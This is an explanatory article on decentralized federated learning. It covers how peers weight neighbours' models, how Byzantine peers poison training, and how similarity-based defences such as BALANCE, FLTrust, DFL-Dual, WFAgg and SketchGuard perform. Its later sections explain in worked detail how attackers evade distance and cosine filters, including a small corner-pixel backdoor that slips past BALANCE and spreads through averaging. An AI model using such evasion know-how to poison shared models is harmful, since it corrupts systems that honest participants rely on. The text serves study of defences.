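# Weighting peers by trust or by similarity in decentralized federated learning

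## What does a participant decide when it averages its neighbours' models?

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that many participants hold and do not share. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for mobile phones, where people's photos and typed words are good training material but private. In each round, a central server sends the current model to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains the model further on its own data and returns the result, and the server averages the returned models, weighting each by the number of examples its phone holds.

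A model here is a long list of numbers, its parameters. One of the small digit-recognition networks in the Google experiments has 199,210. Averaging two models means averaging their lists entry by entry, and there is no general reason to expect a good model as a result. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images and then averaged them. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either model alone. So averaging helps when the models are already related, and a server ensures this by starting every round from one shared model.

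The server is also the weak spot. If it crashes, training stops. *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2023) adds that the server receives every participant's model, from which an attacker can partly reconstruct private data, and that its bandwidth runs short as the number of participants grows. Participants must also trust the server, since it can send them any model. Decentralized federated learning (DFL) removes the server. In one current proposal, *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* (2026), the nodes of a mobile network train intrusion detectors and similar security models by exchanging updates with selected neighbours, over links that may change from round to round.

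In each round of DFL, every participant trains its model on its own data, sends the result to its neighbours (the peers to which it has a direct link), receives theirs, and averages the models. Training ends with one model per participant and no global model. Links are usually sparse, because 1,000 participants would need 999,000 messages per round if each sent its model to all the others, and because many devices in a sensor network are out of range of one another. No server provides a common starting point each round, so only the repeated averaging keeps the models related.

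### The averaging step

Call the participant doing the averaging the receiver, i, and write x_i for its model after local training. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, write the update with a single dial, α:

x_i (new) = α · x_i + (1 − α) · (combination of the neighbours' models)

The receiver keeps a share α of its own model and takes the remaining 1 − α from its neighbours' models. It trains alone if α = 1 and discards its own model every round if α = 0. If it combines the neighbours' models by a plain mean, then with α = 0.5 and ten neighbours, each neighbour gets a share of 0.05.

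Nothing obliges the receiver to treat its neighbours equally, though. The general form, which He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, use as their starting point, gives each neighbour j its own aggregation weight w_ij:

x_i (new) = Σ_j w_ij · x_j, with Σ_j w_ij = 1

The sum includes the receiver itself, so w_ii is the old α. These weights are what a participant decides.

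The theory of plain averaging usually assumes that any two honest peers give each other the same weight. Repeated averaging, with no training in between, then brings everyone to the plain average of the starting models. This is no longer guaranteed when each receiver chooses its own weights. Each receiver's weights still sum to 1, but some peers can end up counting for more than others across the network. *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (Ye, Sun and Ling, 2025) includes a separate term for this imbalance, because the attack-resistant averaging rules it studies guarantee only that each receiver's own weights sum to 1.

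### How far one neighbour moves the receiver

Because the weights sum to 1, x_i equals Σ_j w_ij · x_i. Subtract that from both sides of the general formula and the update becomes a sum of differences:

x_i (new) − x_i = Σ_j w_ij · (x_j − x_i)

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, write averaging in essentially this way from the outset, and it is the more useful form here, since each neighbour now has a term to itself. The length of neighbour j's term is its one-round influence:

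influence of j on i = w_ij · ‖x_j − x_i‖

The double bars stand for ordinary distance: take the difference in each parameter, square it, add up, take the root.

Suppose an honest neighbour has weight 0.3 and sends a model at distance 1 from the receiver's. It moves the receiver's model by 0.3. A second neighbour, which the receiver rates poorly, has a weight of only 0.05 but sends a model at distance 1,000. It moves the receiver's model by 50, more than 160 times as far. To limit the second neighbour's effect to 0.3, the receiver would have to cut that neighbour's weight to 0.0003, and the neighbour could then send a model even further away.

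Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single bad participant can make any weighted sum equal any value it chooses, as long as its weight is not zero. In their setting, a server combines gradients (the directions in which training wants to shift the parameters), but the same algebra applies to averaging models. The attacker works out what everyone else contributes, subtracts that from the result it wants, and divides by its own weight. Suppose a model has one parameter, and the receiver and honest neighbours all have the value 2 and together hold 0.95 of the weight, so they contribute 1.9. An attacker with the remaining 0.05 that wants the receiver's average to be 10 sends (10 − 1.9) / 0.05 = 162. If the attacker's weight were only 0.005 and the others held 0.995, it would get the same result by sending 1,602.

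This recipe requires knowledge of the other models, which Blanchard and colleagues assume the attacker has. Without it, the attacker has less control over where the average ends up but can still move it just as far. A small weight alone does not limit a sender's influence, so the receiver has to know which senders to exclude and give them a weight of exactly zero.

The damage also spreads beyond the receiver, which passes on its displaced model in the next round, presumably in good faith. If a neighbour's model is where the receiver's used to be, and the neighbour gives the receiver a weight of 0.3, the neighbour's model moves by about 15 of those 50 units. The neighbour then sends that model onwards.

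### Honest peers whose models differ

Honest participants' models move apart when they train on different data, so distance between models is not by itself a sign of trouble. Participants' data are typically non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), meaning that the distribution differs from one participant to the next. McMahan and colleagues treated this as a defining feature of the problem, since the data on a phone reflect one user and not the population. The literature often calls the resulting divergence "client drift", an unfortunate name because nothing has to change over time for it to happen.

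A participant's data can change over time, which is separate from differences between participants. *FedDAA* (2025), a method for adapting to such change in the server setting, calls data heterogeneous in space if two participants' distributions differ at the same moment, and heterogeneous in time if one participant's distribution differs from its own a step earlier. *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* (2026) lists innocent causes such as changes in user behaviour, in the condition of sensors and in the way data come in. Peng, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Federated Learning under Concept Drift*, found that periodic, gradual and random change affect federated learning differently.

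A peer is drifting when its model slowly becomes less useful to the peers that receive it. For example, a camera whose lens clouds over a little more each week follows the protocol exactly, but its model still gets worse. Slow, deliberate poisoning can produce the same pattern, and so can a real change in the world that alters a peer's data. If the other peers will meet the same change next month, that peer has only met it early and is not drifting, and its neighbours would benefit from including its model in their averages.

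### Byzantine peers and poisoning

The worst-case peer is called Byzantine, a term from distributed computing. It may send anything, including different models to different neighbours, and may collude with others. In the threat model of He and colleagues, it also knows everyone's data, models and algorithm. It can influence honest participants only through the messages it sends, because it cannot tamper with their machines or with messages between them.

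A neighbour can send harmful models without being malicious. Gaucher and colleagues list faulty software and corrupted local data among the causes, alongside hacked devices. The worst-case definition is convenient because a receiver that can withstand anything does not need to work out the cause.

Deliberate attacks take two forms. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data of a peer it controls and lets training run as usual. The standard example is flipping labels, such as labelling pictures of cats as dogs. In model poisoning, the attacker edits the parameters before sending them. The type of attack affects the attacker's influence, because a model produced by real training, even on bad data, will usually lie at a fairly ordinary distance from the others. The neighbour at distance 1,000 has almost certainly either edited its parameters or suffered a fault.

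Attacks also differ in aim. Fang and colleagues call an attack untargeted if it is meant to make predictions worse in general, and targeted if it is meant to change them only on inputs the attacker chooses. A targeted attack is harder to notice because a model can do well on nearly every test example and still fail on the few the attacker targets.

An attacker can also choose when to attack. *TrustChain* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) is designed for nodes that behave honestly until they see an opportunity to attack. Unlike systems in which participants average their neighbours' models, it uses a blockchain and a single chosen aggregator each round, but the tactic doesn't depend on either, so a node's clean record doesn't guarantee that it will stay honest.

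### What the receiver cannot see

The receiver gets a list of numbers from each neighbour, but it cannot see the data behind them or how the neighbour produced them. Gabrielli and colleagues trace the exposure to poisoning to this limitation, which results from the privacy protection that motivated the design. The receiver gets nothing directly from participants other than its neighbours, so it cannot tell whether a neighbour sent the same model to everyone, or whether an unusual model is unique or typical of a region of the network to which it has no link.

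He et al. use a thought experiment to show how much error this can cause. Two groups of honest peers, A and B, have one link between them, and each also has one link to a Byzantine peer. Everyone in A holds the value 0, and the task is to find the average over all honest peers. In one world, B also holds 0, while the Byzantine peer pretends to be the gateway to a group just like B that holds 1. In the other world, B holds 1 and the pretended group holds 0. In both worlds, A sees one link leading to zeros and the other to ones. The right answer is 0 in the first world and 0.5 in the second, so whatever value A settles on is off by at least 0.25 in one of them. No averaging rule can avoid this, because A has no information that distinguishes the two worlds. *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* (2023) goes further and concludes that removing the server always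 makes learning less robust.

With a trusted server, the natural measure of the threat is the fraction of participants that are bad. In DFL, He and colleagues argue, that fraction is irrelevant, and the measure that matters is the Byzantine weight δ, the total aggregation weight that a receiver gives to its Byzantine neighbours. A receiver with one Byzantine neighbour at weight 0.4 has δ = 0.4, while a receiver with eight at 0.01 each has δ = 0.08. If all the bad models lie at distance 10, they can move the first receiver by 4 and the second by at most 0.8, even if all eight push in the same direction. The number of Byzantine neighbours is equivalent to δ as a measure only when a receiver weights all its neighbours equally.

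A receiver does not know its own δ because it does not know which neighbours are Byzantine, but it partly controls δ by setting the weights. A rule that moves weight from Byzantine neighbours to honest ones lowers δ without anyone leaving the network, while a rule that Byzantine neighbours can fool raises it.

### Whether to average at all

A participant can always ignore its neighbours and train alone. The accuracy it reaches this way is the local-only baseline, and any rule for weighting neighbours should beat it. Surprisingly, researchers seldom checked this. In 2022, He and colleagues complained that earlier work on attack-resistant decentralized training offered no evidence of doing better than training alone.

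Collaboration can produce a less accurate model than training alone. *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (2024) reports experiments with a server and 20 participants with non-IID data. When nine of the participants were adversaries, a state-of-the-art robust method fell below 50% accuracy on the participants' own test data, and training alone could do better. This is an extreme case because nearly half the participants were hostile.

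Ye and colleagues' theory supports a milder version of the same worry. Without attackers, their bound on the gap between performance on training data and on new data shrinks as the participants collect more samples. Byzantine peers add a term to the bound that depends on how much the honest participants' data differ and does not shrink with more samples. The proofs assume a bowl-shaped error surface, which neural networks do not have, but the implication seems right: a participant with plenty of its own data has the least to gain from its neighbours, and bad neighbours can harm it as much as they harm anyone else.

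### Three questions behind one weight

When a receiver sets the weight w_ij, it decides, separately or together, whether the peer's model resembles its own, whether the peer is reliable, and how far the peer's model may change its own.

Trust and similarity can easily give different answers about the same neighbour. A children's hospital that averages with general hospitals will send them models unlike their own, yet it may be the most careful participant in the network. Similarity tests, which accept or reject a neighbour by the distance or angle between models, are liable to rate it poorly. An attacker can do well on the same tests by keeping its model close to its neighbours' models. *ProDiGy* (2025), a defence for federated learning with a central server, starts from the problem that when honest participants' data vary, colluding attackers can go unnoticed by sending harmful updates that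 look much like honest ones.

A reliable neighbour can still send a model that is far from the receiver's own. Suppose a receiver has reasonably given a weight of 0.3 to a neighbour after 500 good rounds. In round 501, a software fault scrambles the neighbour's parameters, and its model arrives at distance 1,000. The receiver moves by 300, whereas a distrusted neighbour with weight 0.05 would have moved it by only 50 from the same distance. Clipping would limit the damage by treating any model beyond a set distance as if it were at that distance. But a receiver that relies on clipping alone will still move a short distance towards a bad neighbour's model each round.

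## How do similarity-based rules accept or reject a neighbour?

A receiver that rejects a bad neighbour's model, instead of clipping it, gives it a weight of zero. To reject models by similarity, the receiver needs a reference to compare them with. The obvious choice is the model it has just trained itself, because no neighbour has influenced that model since the last averaging step. BALANCE, a rule proposed by Fang and colleagues, uses only this reference.

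### The acceptance test in BALANCE

In round t of T, the receiver accepts neighbour j if

‖x_i − x_j‖ ≤ r · exp(−κ · λ(t)) · ‖x_i‖

Here ‖x_i‖ is the norm of the receiver's own model, or its distance from a model whose parameters are all zero. The acceptance radius starts at a fraction r of that norm, and κ and the increasing function λ(t) set how fast it shrinks. Fang and colleagues use r = 0.3, κ = 1 and λ(t) = t/T, so the radius is 30% of the norm in the first round, 0.3 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 18% halfway through, and 0.3 × e^(−1) ≈ 11% at the end. A receiver whose model has norm 20 therefore accepts models within 6 of its own at the start of training and within about 2.2 at the end.

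The receiver gives its own model weight α and splits the remaining weight equally among the neighbours it has accepted. The neighbour at distance 1,000 in the earlier example is rejected, so it no longer affects the receiver's model.

This single test checks both length and direction. In the first round, a model pointing in the same direction as the receiver's model passes if it is 0.7 to 1.3 times as long, and a model of equal length passes if the angle between them is at most about 17 degrees. By the last round, the limits tighten to 0.89 to 1.11 times the length and about 6 degrees.

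The test also limits how far neighbours can move the receiver. Every accepted model lies within the radius, and the accepted neighbours together hold 1 − α of the weight, so they can move the receiver by at most (1 − α) times the radius. With α = 0.5 and a norm of 20, the limit is 3 in the first round and 1.1 in the last, however many of the accepted neighbours are Byzantine. BALANCE's limit applies to each round separately, so a neighbour that stays inside the radius can push the receiver again in the next round.

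A single neighbour's share of that movement depends on how many others pass. If the receiver accepts all ten of its neighbours, each gets a weight of 0.05. If it accepts only one, that one gets 0.5. Rejecting honest neighbours is therefore harmful even when the receiver could do without their models, because their weight goes to the neighbours that remain. If no neighbour passes, the published formula divides by zero, and the sensible reading is that the receiver keeps its own model for that round.

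The radius shrinks because honest models should draw closer together as training converges, which makes a given distance more suspicious later in training. Fang and colleagues also tested a fixed 30% radius, which made little difference under most attacks. Its error was within 0.01 of the original's under every attack except the strongest, where it was 0.14 instead of 0.11. They suggest that late attacks do less harm anyway. With a different rule, the coordinate-wise median, error reached 0.55 when neighbours attacked only in the first half of training and 0.38 when they attacked only in the second half.

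Another version accepted only neighbours at or below the median distance, so it rejected about half of them even without an attack. Its error rose to 0.18 under one attack. Setting κ too high also causes honest neighbours to be rejected, because the radius then shrinks faster than the honest models converge.

### The convergence theorems

Fang and colleagues prove two theorems about BALANCE. The first covers strongly convex (bowl-shaped) error surfaces. After T rounds, the expected gap between an honest participant's loss and the lowest possible loss is at most

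(1 − μη)^T · (starting gap) + 2Lησ²/μ + 2rρψ(1 − α)/(μη)

The learning rate η is the size of a training step. The constants μ and L are the least and greatest curvature of the surface, σ² is the noise in the gradients, ρ is the steepest slope the theorem allows, and ψ is the largest model norm it allows. The second theorem drops the bowl shape, so it can apply to neural networks, and bounds the squared slope averaged over the training run:

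2 · (starting gap)/(ηT) + 4Lησ² + 4rρψ(1 − α)/η

A small average slope means that training is near a point where it would stop, which is not necessarily the best point. Both theorems also require the honest peers to remain connected after all malicious peers are removed.

In both bounds, the starting gap shrinks as quickly as it would without attackers, which is why the paper claims that attacks do not hurt the convergence rate. But the term containing r never disappears, so it limits how good the final model is guaranteed to be.

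In the bowl-shaped case, this term comes from the balance between averaging and training. One averaging step moves the receiver by at most (1 − α)rψ. On a surface with slope at most ρ, that raises the loss by up to about ρ(1 − α)rψ. The theorem caps r so that the correction for curvature is no larger than this, which makes the total increase at most 2rρψ(1 − α). Each training step removes a fraction μη of the remaining gap to the minimum loss, so the two effects cancel when the gap reaches 2rρψ(1 − α)/(μη). A lower learning rate makes this gap larger, because each training step then lowers the loss by less. Averaging can still raise the loss by as much as before, since the radius depends on the norm of the model.

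The term is large in the paper's digit experiments, where r = 0.3, α = 0.5 and η = 0.0003 make it 2,000ρψ in the second theorem. The theorem assumes that the slope never exceeds ρ, so the squared slope cannot exceed ρ² whatever the receiver does. The bound is therefore tighter than ρ² only if ρ is more than 2,000 times ψ, which seems very unlikely for an ordinary network. The proof uses r throughout, but accounting for the shrinking radius would not fix this, because with κ = 1 the true radius never falls below 37% of its starting value.

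The bound also counts the influence of every accepted neighbour as harm, even when the neighbour is honest. Its last term is zero when α = 1, meaning the participant trains alone. This is more reasonable given the assumption that each honest participant's gradient equals, on average, the gradient of the loss over the whole population. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to assuming IID data. A participant with such data is already moving toward the right model and needs neighbours only to reduce noise. The theorems therefore limit the harm averaging can do but can't show that averaging is beneficial.

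*Screen Before You Fetch* (Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues, 2025) removes the IID assumption for a method built around BALANCE. It lets each participant's gradient differ from the population's by up to ζ, which adds a term 3ζ² to the bound on the average squared gradient norm. More training does not reduce this term. The paper also proves a bound for the average of the honest models, in which only the weight given to accepted Byzantine neighbours counts as displacement. This bound requires any two honest peers that accept each other to give each other the same weight, which BALANCE's equal split among accepted neighbours does not ensure.

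### BALANCE in experiments

The experimental case for BALANCE is much stronger than the theoretical one. In the main experiment by Fang and colleagues, 20 participants, 4 of them malicious, train an image classifier for 2,000 rounds on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each participant has 10 neighbours, and the data are strongly non-IID, with about 80% of each participant's examples coming from a single digit. The other real datasets are Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CelebA (faces, classified as smiling or not smiling) and motion recordings from 30 smartphone users, each treated as a participant with 15 neighbours. Fang and colleagues report the test error of the worst-off honest participant, averaged over ten runs. This measure is demanding because the average error across participants can be low even when one participant's model has failed.

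The attacks range from crude to well informed:

- Label flipping teaches the malicious participants' models that 3s are 5s, and the feature attack replaces their training inputs with noise.
- The Gaussian attack sends random numbers in place of a model.
- The Krum and Trim attacks craft models to defeat two older aggregation rules, Krum and the trimmed mean.
- The backdoor attack trains a model to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern appears, then multiplies its parameters by the number of participants.
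- The adaptive attack uses full knowledge of BALANCE and of every honest model to add small, harmful changes to honest models.

| Attack | Plain averaging, digits | BALANCE, digits | BALANCE, clothing | BALANCE, phone sensors | BALANCE, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Label flipping | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Feature | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
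| Gaussian | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Krum | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Trim | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Backdoor, test error | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Backdoor, success rate | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Adaptive | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

Most of the attacks raise plain averaging's error on the ten digits to 0.90, which is no better than guessing. BALANCE stays within 0.01 of its attack-free error on the digits and within 0.03 on every dataset. It also beats the local-only baseline, which has an error of 0.29 on the digits. On a fifth, synthetic dataset, where the model is a linear regression and the theory for bowl-shaped losses applies, BALANCE's mean squared error was 0.36 without an attack and under every attack.

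Some rows are more informative than others. Even plain averaging has an error of only 0.10 on the digits under label flipping, so a low error there is weak evidence that a rule is robust. The "a little is enough" attack, which measures how much honest models vary and shifts its own by a small multiple of that variation, is also a weak test. BALANCE had an error of 0.10 under it, and plain averaging had only 0.13. The Dissensus attack, designed for decentralized networks, tries to drive honest participants apart and is a much harder test. It raised the error to 0.91 for plain averaging and 0.87 for the coordinate-wise median, while BALANCE stayed at 0.10.

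A receiver that uses its own model as the reference also doesn't need most of its neighbours to be honest. Rules based on the middle of the received models fail once enough neighbours are malicious to control where the middle lies. BALANCE withstood all the attacks when half the participants were malicious, and the adaptive attack even when 80% were. Its advantage was clearest in a ring, where each participant had only two neighbours. There, the median and the trimmed mean had errors of 0.90 under every attack except label flipping, while the error of BALANCE never exceeded 0.12.

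When each participant had examples of only three digits, BALANCE had an error of 0.10 without attackers and at most 0.14 with them, even though such strongly non-IID data drive honest models apart. By default, all participants start from the same model and mix their models in every round, which presumably keeps honest models within 30% of each other even when their data have little in common.

Fang and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with a different starting model for each participant, and BALANCE did just as well, with errors of 0.10 or 0.11. This result is hard to explain, because two long lists of independent random numbers with the same norm lie about 1.41 norms apart, far outside a radius of 0.3. Receivers should therefore have rejected everyone and trained alone, with errors near 0.29. Perhaps the starting models were not very different, or local training quickly brought them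 closer. Until someone checks this, it would be unwise to rely on BALANCE in a network whose participants start independently.

### Similarity under the name of trust

Some published "trust scores" measure only similarity, and FLTrust is the best example. In its original form, it runs on a server that trains a reference model on its own small, trusted dataset. The server gives more weight to participants whose updates point in a similar direction to the reference model's. The trusted dataset provides some independent evidence, but the score itself is a cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites.

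DFL has no server and no such dataset, so the version that Fang and colleagues adapted for their comparison uses the receiver's own model as the reference. If a neighbour's model has a positive cosine similarity to it, the receiver rescales that model to the length of its own and includes it in the average. This procedure does not assess whether the neighbour is reliable, so in the terms used here it is a similarity-based rule. It is much more lenient than BALANCE. Any angle under 90 degrees passes, so even after rescaling, an accepted model can differ from the receiver's by up to 1.41 times the receiver's norm. For a receiver with norm 20, that is a distance of 28, whereas BALANCE would allow 6.

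This leniency shows in the results. On the digits, the adapted FLTrust had an error of 0.10 without attackers and 0.88 under the Trim attack. The wide angle seems a better explanation than the one Fang and colleagues give, which is that varied data lead receivers to mistake many honest neighbours for malicious ones. The data were just as varied in the attack-free run, where the error was low, so they cannot be the whole explanation. The wide angle would also account for the uneven results under the Gaussian attack, where the error was 0.13 on digits but 0.90 on clothing, because random noise has a positive cosine similarity to any given model about half the time.

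The backdoor attack was worse, though test error does not show it. The error on ordinary digits was still 0.10, but the trigger worked 73% of the time. The attackers multiply their models by 20, so a model that had ordinary length before the multiplication ends up about 19 norms away, and BALANCE rejects it immediately. FLTrust shrinks the model back to ordinary length, which removes the clearest sign of the attack, and keeps its direction, including the backdoor.

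Sun, Liu and colleagues, in *Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping*, also use the word "trust" for a similarity. Their method, DFL-Dual, sorts neighbours into groups, and a group's trust score is the average cosine similarity between its members' models and the receiver's own. The grouping is more elaborate than the score:

1. The receiver computes the distance between every pair of models in its neighbourhood, including its own.
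2. It estimates what data could have produced each neighbour's latest training step. To do this it adjusts a set of artificial inputs until they would have changed the model in roughly the same way, and then measures how far apart these artificial datasets are.
3. It adds the two distances together, with a weight on the model distance and a cap on the total.
4. For each participant in turn, it splits the others into two groups by their distance from that participant, and keeps the group with the higher trust score. The summed distance to that group, divided by the same sum for the receiver itself, gives the participant's divergence rate.
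5. It splits everyone into two groups by divergence rate, and averages the models of the group with the higher trust score.

The artificial data seem to help, at least on simple images. When Sun and colleagues left them out and grouped neighbours by model distance alone, a backdoor version of "a little is enough" succeeded on 96% of triggered digits, compared with 0.6% under the full method. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, leaving them out made almost no difference. The trust score mattered too. When the tighter group was chosen instead of the more similar one, the scaled backdoor succeeded on 95% of triggered digits. With the full method, that backdoor's success rate stayed low even when 80% of the participants were malicious.

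The receiver reconstructs the artificial data from the model that the neighbour sent, so a neighbour that controls its model also controls the data, and they are not an independent check. DFL-Dual's three comparisons are harder to evade than one, but all three compare only models. The receiver also has to run a small optimisation for every neighbour in every round, whereas BALANCE only requires computing a distance.

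### Combining several filters

*Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* (Cajaraville-Aboy, Fernández-Vilas and colleagues, 2024) proposes WFAgg, a rule that puts every neighbour's model through three filters and ignores any model that doesn't pass at least two. A distance filter and a cosine filter compare the model with the coordinate-wise median of all the models received. The third filter compares it with the same neighbour's previous model and rejects it if the change is unusually large or small for that neighbour.

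The filters also set each neighbour's weight. Passing the distance filter adds 0.4 to a neighbour's score, the cosine filter 0.4 and the history filter 0.2. Suppose four neighbours pass all three, a fifth passes only distance and cosine, and the other three fail. The first four score 1 each and the fifth scores 0.8, for a total of 4.8. Neighbours together make up 80% of the average in the published settings, so each of the first four gets a weight of 0.8 × 1/4.8 ≈ 0.17, the fifth gets 0.13 and the three that fail get 0. The weights therefore differ much less among neighbours that pass than between those that pass and those that fail.

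Measuring from the median protects a receiver whose own model has gone wrong, but it again requires an honest majority. The receiver must also guess the number of malicious neighbours, f. The distance and cosine filters each keep exactly K − f − 1 of the K models received, which is five out of eight with f = 2. Each filter therefore discards three honest models if nobody is malicious, and keeps at least one malicious model if four of the eight are malicious.

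The history filter is the only one of the three that uses evidence from earlier rounds, so it comes closest to assessing the neighbour itself. But it measures consistency, and a neighbour can be consistently harmful. Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues acknowledge this, which is partly why they require a second filter to agree. The history filter is also strict with honest neighbours, because the change must lie within one standard deviation of its recent average in both distance and angle. If the changes followed a normal distribution, an honest neighbour would fail the distance test about a third of the time.

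The paper reports better accuracy than two established filtering rules designed for federated learning with a central server, but the test was easy. The data were IID digits, training lasted ten rounds, and no participant had more than two malicious neighbours out of eight. Honest models should closely resemble one another here, which is when similarity works best.

Another kind of second filter tests how well the models perform. UBAR, for example, first picks the neighbours whose models are nearest to the receiver's, then keeps only those whose models have a lower loss than the receiver's own. This adds evidence other than similarity, but the receiver must run every shortlisted model on data.

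### What a distance test costs

A large part of the case for similarity-based rules is that they need little computation and communication. BALANCE goes through the parameters once per neighbour and sends no more messages than plain averaging, whereas participants in LEARN, an earlier attack-resistant method, exchange updates 11 times in round 2,000 before they exchange models. The receiver needs no held-out data and no record of a neighbour's past behaviour, so the test works on a new neighbour in the first round. The test also stops large deviations, the kind that can ruin a model in a single step.

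Receiving the models is the most demanding step, because a receiver has to download each model in full before it can measure the distance to it, even if it then rejects the model. Rangwala and colleagues calculate that a participant with 299 neighbours and a model of 60 million parameters receives 72 gigabytes per round before it can reject any of them. Their method, SketchGuard, makes a first decision using a short summary of each model, called a sketch. It assigns each parameter to one of 400 buckets with a random plus or minus sign, and the sketch is the list of bucket totals. The distance between two sketches approximates the distance between the models, so the receiver can apply the BALANCE test to the sketches and download only the models that pass.

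Many models share any given sketch, so an attacker that knows in advance which parameter goes into which bucket can build a harmful model whose sketch looks harmless. To prevent this, SketchGuard makes every participant commit to its model by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint before anyone draws the round's random assignment of parameters to buckets. After downloading a model, the receiver checks it against the fingerprint and the sketch, then applies the exact BALANCE test. A neighbour found to have sent a false sketch or fingerprint is excluded for the rest of training.

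The exact test is needed because small errors in the sketch can let through models that lie just outside the acceptance radius. When Rangwala and colleagues had attackers place their models 5% outside it, about 18% of attempts passed the sketch test. On a set of handwritten letters and digits, the error rose from 0.29 to 0.68 without the exact test, but was the same as for ordinary BALANCE when the test was included.

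How much data transfer SketchGuard saves depends on how many models BALANCE would have rejected. With 30% of participants malicious, it moved 30% less data than BALANCE under attacks that the filter catches. It saved nothing under the "a little is enough" attack, because BALANCE accepted those models and the receiver had to download them. When every participant was honest, it also saved no data, and its extra steps made each round 21% longer.

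These runs used r = 2, which Rangwala and colleagues describe as BALANCE's published default, although Fang and colleagues set it to 0.3. At r = 2, a receiver in the first round would accept its own model with the sign of every parameter reversed, because the distance between the two models is twice the original's norm. BALANCE let the "a little is enough" attack through at this radius, but that is not evidence that it would do so at 0.3.

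## When does similarity miss a drifting or poisoned peer?

A similarity-based rule measures how far a neighbour's model lies from a reference, whatever radius the rule uses. The harm a model does depends on which parameters differ and what they control, so a model close to the reference can be disastrous even though a more distant one may be harmless.

### Small changes that do harm

Suppose an honest update (the change one round of training makes to a model) has length 1. A poisoned update contains the same change plus a harmful part of length 0.3 at right angles to it. The poisoned update has length √(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 1.04, and its cosine similarity to the honest update is 1/1.04 ≈ 0.96, an angle of about 17 degrees, so it would pass most similarity tests.

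Two honest peers with non-IID data can easily score lower than the poisoned update. Suppose their updates share a component of length 1, and each also has its own component of length 0.5, orthogonal to the shared one and to the other peer's. Their cosine similarity is 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8. A threshold strict enough to reject the poisoned update would also make these two peers reject each other. An honest pair would score above 0.96 only if each peer's own component were less than about 21% as long as the shared one.

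Rules that compare whole models are even less sensitive, because one round's update is usually small compared with the model. If the update is 5% of the model's norm, the harmful part is 1.5% of that norm. BALANCE's radius in the published settings never falls below 11% of the norm.

A backdoor fits into such a small change because it only has to work on inputs that honest data do not contain. A simple digit recogniser might score each digit by multiplying every pixel by a weight and adding up the results. The corners of a handwritten digit image are nearly always black (value 0), so the weights on corner pixels rarely affect the scores. If the nine weights linking a 3-by-3 corner patch to the digit 7 each rise by 0.5, turning the patch white (value 1) raises the score for 7 by 4.5. With the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, this multiplies the odds of a 7 by e^4.5 ≈ 90. The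 parameters have moved by only 0.5 × √9 = 1.5. For a model of norm 20, that is a 7.5% change, which BALANCE would accept even in the last round.

Honest training does not undo the change, because images with black corners give it no reason to adjust those weights, and averaging then spreads the change. Suppose every honest participant accepts ten neighbours with α = 0.5, and one of the ten always sends the altered weights. If nothing else changes those weights, each round closes 5% of the gap between the honest participants' values and the attacker's. Every honest participant has adopted half of the change after 14 rounds and 90% after 45. The rate will differ in real networks, but the change spreads by the same mechanism.

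BALANCE kept backdoor success rates low in tests where the attackers scaled up their models, so it could reject those models for their length alone. Fang and colleagues also tested attacks that stay close to honest models, but those aimed to raise test error, not to plant a backdoor.

### Attacks designed to stay similar

The "a little is enough" attack and two later ones, Min-Max and Min-Sum, exploit the natural spread of honest updates. According to *DMPA* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025), Min-Max and Min-Sum both push against the direction of training, but Min-Max limits the greatest distance between the poisoned update and any honest one, while Min-Sum limits the total distance to all of them. Non-IID data help such attackers because honest updates then vary more, which gives the attackers more room to hide and forces the receiver to set a looser threshold.

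*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes modern attacks as explicitly optimising their updates to pass common defences. Its own defence still relies mainly on cosine similarity, but it can give borderline updates less weight to limit the damage from mistakes.

Most of these attacks assume a server, and many need information from it. The DMPA attack is built for DFL and needs only the models of the participants the attacker controls. The attacker uses the differences between those models to choose a damaging direction, and the controlled participants all push in that direction. Feng and colleagues report that, on three image datasets and in fully connected, star and ring networks, DMPA consistently did more damage than earlier attacks. The data were IID, so the experiments don't show how well the attack works when honest models differ widely.

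Colluding attackers can also split a backdoor, each planting one fragment of the trigger so that no single model stands out. According to *Unveiling Hidden Threats* (2025), this dilutes the backdoor, so the attackers need more poisoned examples, and the extra examples produce visible anomalies when a server combines the updates. A receiver that tests each neighbour separately, as BALANCE does, would not see these anomalies.

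### Backdoors in DFL experiments

Without a defence, a single attacker can plant a backdoor in other participants' models. In *Your Neighbors Know*, Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) trained 16 participants, one of them malicious, on non-IID CIFAR-10 photographs. The backdoor trigger worked more than 60% of the time on average across the honest participants' models, and more than 80% of the time in the attacker's direct neighbours' models.

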